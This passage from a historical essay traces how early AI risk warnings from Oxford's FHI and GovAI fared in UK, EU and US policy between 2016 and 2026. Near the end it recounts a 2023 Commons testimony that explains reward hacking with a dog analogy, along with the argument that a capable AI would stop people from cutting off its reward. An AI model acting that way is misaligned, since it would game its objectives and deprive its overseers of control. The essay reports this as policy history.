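Accounts differ on why the center left Oxford. Sandberg wrote that it wanted to escape the philosophy faculty's administrative restrictions. According to GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, the immediate cause was DeepMind's offer of a senior job to Dafoe. Oxford told the center that he could not hold both posts and that its status as an Oxford research center depended on his appointment. The staff had already considered becoming a nonprofit to support "the longtermist AI governance community", meaning people who give great weight to the interests of future generations, and they expected the change to mean much less administrative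 work. By then, most of the center's members were at other universities, companies and think tanks. The accounts are compatible, since the bureaucracy could have made leaving attractive before the DeepMind offer forced a decision.

A reader of the announcement immediately saw a problem, since GovAI studied how states might regulate AI companies and one of its leaders would now work for a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. One of GovAI's staff answered that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decisions and that industry would not have a majority on the board. These are sensible rules, but besides prestige, the university had provided a rule against holding both jobs, which protects a researcher's independence more simply than a promise to withdraw from decisions.

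After the move, GovAI looked more like a community organization. When it relaunched, it thanked Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds for their money and the Centre for Effective Altruism for temporarily serving as its fiscal sponsor. But GovAI stayed in Oxford, in the same building as FHI, and its acting director, Garfinkel, was still an FHI research fellow.

GovAI kept its audience in government after leaving Oxford. As of 2026 it has offices in Washington and London, and says it has contributed to US federal policy processes and to the research programs of Britain's AI Security Institute. Its former fellows and staff have worked in the US Senate, several US departments and the EU's AI Office. These are GovAI's own claims, though the jobs at least would be easy to check. The move is also an imperfect test of whether the Oxford affiliation mattered, because GovAI took with it the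 reputation it had made there, and governments became far more interested in AI in the years that followed. The move shows that an Oxford title was not necessary in the 2020s, but the same people without one might have found it much harder to get a hearing in 2018.

### The closure of FHI

Sandberg wrote that the philosophy faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020, and that lead researchers and most of the institute's promising junior staff eventually left. One administrator invented a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number needed to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Open Philanthropy paid $400,000 toward FHI's administration through Effective Ventures Foundation UK, an effective altruist charity. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute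 closed on 16 April 2024.

Sandberg was the source for the explanation of bureaucratic hurdles in press coverage such as The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*. He was an interested party, but he also blamed FHI. He wrote that it had not invested enough in university politics, had several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages, and had kept an informal structure for too long as it grew to about 40 staff.

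Someone who considers FHI a community project could say that the faculty closed it after recognizing that it did not belong there, since few departments would leave much of their largest donation unspent if they thought of the work as their own. But Sandberg reported no complaint about the quality of FHI's research, and faculties sometimes close respected units for administrative reasons. The closure also shows that Oxford had authority over FHI all along, which counts against the idea that the institute was part of the university only in name.

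Oxford still works on AI governance. Its Martin School, which provided FHI's first funding, now has its own AI Governance Initiative. In March 2025 the initiative received a grant of about £4.3 million over four years for a technical program on governing AI, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative*. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant.

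## Whether the early warnings changed government policy

GovAI could show that governments had listened to its researchers, but not that any government had acted on what they said. A strict test is whether a government made a rule, spent money or opened an office because of the warnings. A looser test also counts the later careers of the people who gave the warnings, since a researcher whose advice officials ignored in 2016 might be working with them a few years later. The strict test is easier to apply, especially in Britain, where MPs had asked ministers for something specific.

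### The commission Britain did not create

The Commons committee wanted a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, with a remit broad enough to cover general AI. MPs did not present the commission to the public as covering general AI. Wired-GOV's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) quoted Tania Mathias, the interim chair, as saying that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*, and that current machines had "narrow and specific roles".

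The Turing Institute wrote a letter about the proposed commission nine days after the report came out, and the committee published the letter on 3 November 2016, according to UK Parliament. Academics also liked the idea. In *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017) compared the American, British and European reports and called the commission "an excellent suggestion". All five worked at both the Oxford Internet Institute and the Turing Institute, which would have housed the commission, and they disclosed this. They thought the commission would succeed only if government, industry and researchers relied on its advice.

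Ministers replied to the MPs on 16 January 2017. The next day, in a Royal Society statement (2017), Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, who co-chaired a project on data governance, welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" to find good principles and sound regulation. This was much less than a standing commission, which ministers never set up at the Turing Institute.

By June 2018 the UK government had created another body, the Office for Artificial Intelligence. It was also planning an AI Council and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, according to its *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018). The Turing Institute became the national research center for AI, but its job did not include advising on limits to AI.

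The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation came closest to what the MPs had wanted, since its staff would consult the public and advise on ethics. But ministers defined its work in terms of data, a remit that does not easily cover an AI that resists correction. The Centre would respond to public concern about "data driven technologies" and give businesses more certainty about how they could use data.

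The Centre may also have come from an earlier recommendation. Cath and colleagues pointed out that the same Commons committee had already asked for a Council for Data Ethics in its work on big data. The Centre is closer to that council than to the commission in both name and purpose. If ministers were following the earlier recommendation, they would probably have created the Centre even without evidence from the AI risk community.

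Under the heading "Mitigating the risks of artificial intelligence", ministers dealt with legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons. The peers had come nearest to the problem of control when they considered harm from an algorithm that "learns and evolves of its own accord". They wanted the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, to study who would be liable, and ministers agreed to involve it "as appropriate". Liability law determines who pays after an accident, so it does little to prevent the kind Musk and Bostrom had warned of, which might kill everyone.

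Ministers were most reluctant on transparency. Owen Cotton-Barratt had called for it in 2016, and the MPs had quoted him. The peers went further, writing that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless it could explain its decisions, even if this meant delay. Ministers answered that "an overemphasis on transparency" might deter development, and that transparency was sometimes prohibitively difficult for deep learning. They were right that it was difficult, as Nick Jennings had also admitted to the MPs, but that was why people worried about control wanted more work on it.

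The government agreed with the peers that regulating AI as a whole would be inappropriate. Instead it promised £10 million to help regulators support new technologies, and a ministerial group to "scan the horizon" for places where regulation should adapt to support technologies such as AI. Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord had recommended horizon-scanning to the government in 2014, but they wanted the government to look for threats to human survival.

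### What the European Parliament cut and what it added

The plainest official statement of AI risk in this period came from Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament. The Parliament's legal affairs committee made her its rapporteur, the member who drafts a report, for a proposal on robots and civil law. Delvaux had studied Latin, Greek and French, taught classics and held several ministerial posts. "I am not a scientist," she told Weng in *A European perspective on robot law*.

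The European Parliament's *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission*, finished on 31 May 2016, warned that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within "a few decades". If people did not prepare, it said, this could threaten their capacity to control their own creation, and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species". The White House and the Commons committee published their reports more than four months later, and neither gave so strong a warning of its own.

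Delvaux gave no source for the warning, which she could have taken from Hawking, an expert survey or the newspapers. Cath and colleagues traced the Parliament's interest in robots to RoboLaw, a research project by legal scholars, and to a green paper on legal issues in robotics. This explains why the draft dealt mostly with liability, but not where its sentence about survival came from. Without a recorded source, that sentence cannot support any of the three explanations.

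Delvaux herself proposed replacing "within the space of a few decades" in the sentence with "in a long-term perspective", according to Parltrack's *Activities of Mady Delvaux related to 2015/2103(INL)*. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the committee agreed in January, kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect in the long term, without the words about control and survival. The full Parliament adopted this shorter version on 16 February in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017).

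When MEPs deleted the draft's argument for worrying about control of AI, they seem to have been cutting speculation of every kind rather than rejecting AI risk, because the draft's promise of "virtually unbounded prosperity" also disappeared. They also added two measures that address the same worry and were missing from the corresponding parts of Delvaux's draft. They considered it essential "to guarantee that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times", and they called for research into possible long-term risks. Delvaux had asked only for research programs with short-term checks on their results.

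The statement about control may have had little to do with superintelligence. It comes between a remark that robots should complement human abilities and a warning about children and elderly people growing attached to robots. The MEPs also wanted the definition of smart robots to require "at least a minor physical support", and Cath and colleagues criticized the draft for not explicitly covering AI without a body. That is a serious gap for anyone concerned about AI risk, because Obama imagined one program that brings down the stock market and another that launches missiles, and neither would need a body.

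Members also weakened the proposal for a European agency. Delvaux's draft called for its creation, but the resolution only asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to "consider" it. The committee had kept a passage about examining a tax on robots' work, but the Parliament dropped it in the final vote. The resolution passed by more than three to one. The European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics* gives the vote as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, while EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions. The Commission did not have to follow the Parliament's recommendations, but had to give reasons if it refused.

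| Text | AI beyond human ability | What its authors wanted done | What they set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delvaux's draft, May 2016 | Possible within decades, with a threat to control and perhaps survival | A European agency and a register of advanced robots | Little, since the warning was still in the text |
| White House report, October 2016 | A fair account of the fear, including extinction | Monitoring of milestones and a field of safety engineering | Any large effect on current policy |
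| Commons report, October 2016 | Hawking's warning, without an explanation | A standing commission | Expert estimates of when general AI might arrive |
| European Parliament resolution, February 2017 | Possible in the long term | Human control at all times and research on long-term risks | The link to control and survival |

### What "long-term" meant

Cath and colleagues complained that all three reports lacked "an overarching political vision and long-term strategy". They wanted governments to decide what kind of society AI should help to build, guided by human dignity, and to set up an independent international council on AI and data ethics. They did not discuss superintelligence or extinction, the risks Bostrom had warned about, although they worked from Delvaux's draft, which still contained her warning.

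The White House used "long-term" in yet another sense. It wanted the government to fund basic and "long-term" research because private companies were unlikely to invest in it. Many uses of "long-term" in the official documents of 2016 and 2017 are therefore unrelated to losing control of AI.

Cath and colleagues also complicate the argument that academic standing led officials to worry about AI risk, because they had Oxford posts too. An official who asked Oxford in 2017 what the reports had missed might have heard about control from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) or about dignity from the Internet Institute. Both answers would have come with the same prestige, so prestige alone could not have led the official to worry about AI risk.

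They mainly feared that companies would decide what a good society with AI looked like while governments were "unwilling or unable" to. They suspected that the emphasis on ethics training in all three reports might let governments pass responsibility to companies and citizens. They also thought the MPs might have favored DeepMind by visiting it and apparently no other AI company. These concerns are relevant to AI risk, though not directly about it, because a government that lets companies set the standards may leave safety to them as well.

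Two of the five, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, returned to the subject in 2021 with Roberts, Cowls and colleagues. Their paper, *Achieving a 'Good AI Society'*, compares the AI strategies of the EU and the United States. By then many governments had AI strategies, so having one was no longer a sign that a government had heeded a particular warning.

### Washington after Obama

The White House report's recommendation closest to AI risk was that officials should monitor milestones toward general AI. This depended on a subcommittee within the executive branch and on senior officials reading its reports. Obama left office 100 days after the report came out. Holdren and Smith, who had signed its covering letter, also left, and Felten returned to Princeton. Their successors had no legal duty to continue the monitoring.

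Early in 2017, Cath and colleagues saw little attention to AI in the new administration and "limited resources and manpower" to carry out the recommendations. They feared that the accompanying research plan would "remain only aspirational". This was too pessimistic. In September 2018 officials asked the public whether to revise the plan, which suggests they had not abandoned it.

The plan's survival is the AI risk community's best claim to a lasting result in Washington, because the plan covered safety and Jason Matheny reportedly helped lead the work on it. The result was modest because, as Cath and colleagues pointed out, the plan gave federal agencies objectives but did not define their research agendas. The government could also keep consulting the public about research priorities indefinitely without anyone watching for general AI.

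Congress might have provided more continuity, since most of its members would stay after the president left. On 30 November 2016, three weeks after the election, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". The timing suggests that the White House reports may have encouraged it, though senators had also seen the headlines about AI. A hearing puts evidence on the public record, but it does not commit senators to passing a law or oblige the government to reply. On the strict test, the hearing shows only that senators had taken up the subject.

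### Where the people went

Miles Brundage and Carrick Flynn had never expected quick results. They advised people to take government jobs and wait. If that worked, the effects would appear mostly in people's later careers rather than in the official documents of 2016 to 2018.

| Person or group | Early channel | Later position | Main route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | IARPA and the 2016 research plan | Led technology policy at the White House, then ran RAND | Government service, after a period at FHI |
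| Carrick Flynn | FHI's program on AI strategy | Georgetown center founded by Matheny | The AI risk community |
| Allan Dafoe | GovAI and a European Parliament hearing | Senior job at DeepMind | Academic research |
| Dario Amodei | Technical meeting in Pittsburgh | Co-founder and head of Anthropic | AI research in companies |
| GovAI's former fellows and staff | Oxford's governance program | US Senate, US departments and the EU's AI Office | The AI risk community, with an Oxford connection until 2021 |

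Of the four people named, only Matheny went on to shape policy from inside a government. He already held a senior post in 2016, so being heard that year did not start his career. Dafoe and Amodei joined or founded companies that governments would later want to regulate.

GovAI's alumni are better evidence for a delayed effect, because jobs in the Senate and the AI Office are the kind Brundage had in mind. But judging GovAI's list requires knowing how many similar jobs went to people with no ties to FHI. The community's influence was probably substantial if it trained 5 of the 20 people who mattered in some office, but officials may hardly have noticed it if it trained 5 of 500.

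Governments would probably have hired AI advisers once the technology improved dramatically in the early 2020s, even without the early warnings. The AI risk community had candidates ready, so the warnings plausibly influenced who got some of the jobs, but it is much harder to argue that they created the jobs.

### The same committee in 2023

In 2023 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee heard again from Oxford researchers about general AI. Cotton-Barratt had not mentioned extinction in 2016, but Michael Cohen, a doctoral student, told the committee, "It could kill everyone," according to The Independent's *'Superhuman AI' could cause human extinction, MPs told*.

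Cohen used the analogy of a dog trained with treats. The training teaches the dog to do whatever leads to treats, so if it finds the cupboard where they are kept, it can help itself and ignore its owner. This is reward hacking, as in the example of the cleaning robot. The argument for human extinction also requires that a sufficiently capable system would have a reason to stop people from cutting off its reward. Skeptics would do better to question this step, because the dog's behavior is hardly in doubt.

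Michael Osborne, who had told the same committee in June 2016 that general AI was "a very distant prospect", also gave evidence in 2023. He now called the bleak scenario "realistic" and thought that AI could become as good at outwitting people in geopolitics as it was in games. His employer had not changed, so his academic standing cannot explain the difference. In 2016 he had argued that researchers were mainly finding narrow tasks that suited existing methods. By 2023 language models could handle a wide range of tasks with one method, which removed much of his reason for thinking that general AI was distant.

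The researchers' proposals had changed as well. Cotton-Barratt had warned legislators against giving definitive answers too early, but these witnesses wanted governments to regulate AI like nuclear weapons. Osborne was somewhat hopeful because "we have been pretty good at" regulating those weapons. Beckstead and Ord had drawn a gloomier lesson from the Cuban missile crisis. The comparison also has a practical weakness, because inspectors can look for uranium and the plants that enrich it, but anyone with a copy of an AI model can run it on ordinary commercial hardware.

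By late 2026 governments were using the word "superintelligence", which Obama's drafters had associated with science fiction and industry leaders. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", covering internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Days earlier the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The clearest connection to the early warnings is Amodei, whose work on the safety of cleaning robots the White House had cited in 2016. His company, which builds the most advanced AI systems, signed the accord, and he had briefed the UN Security Council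 as its head the week before.
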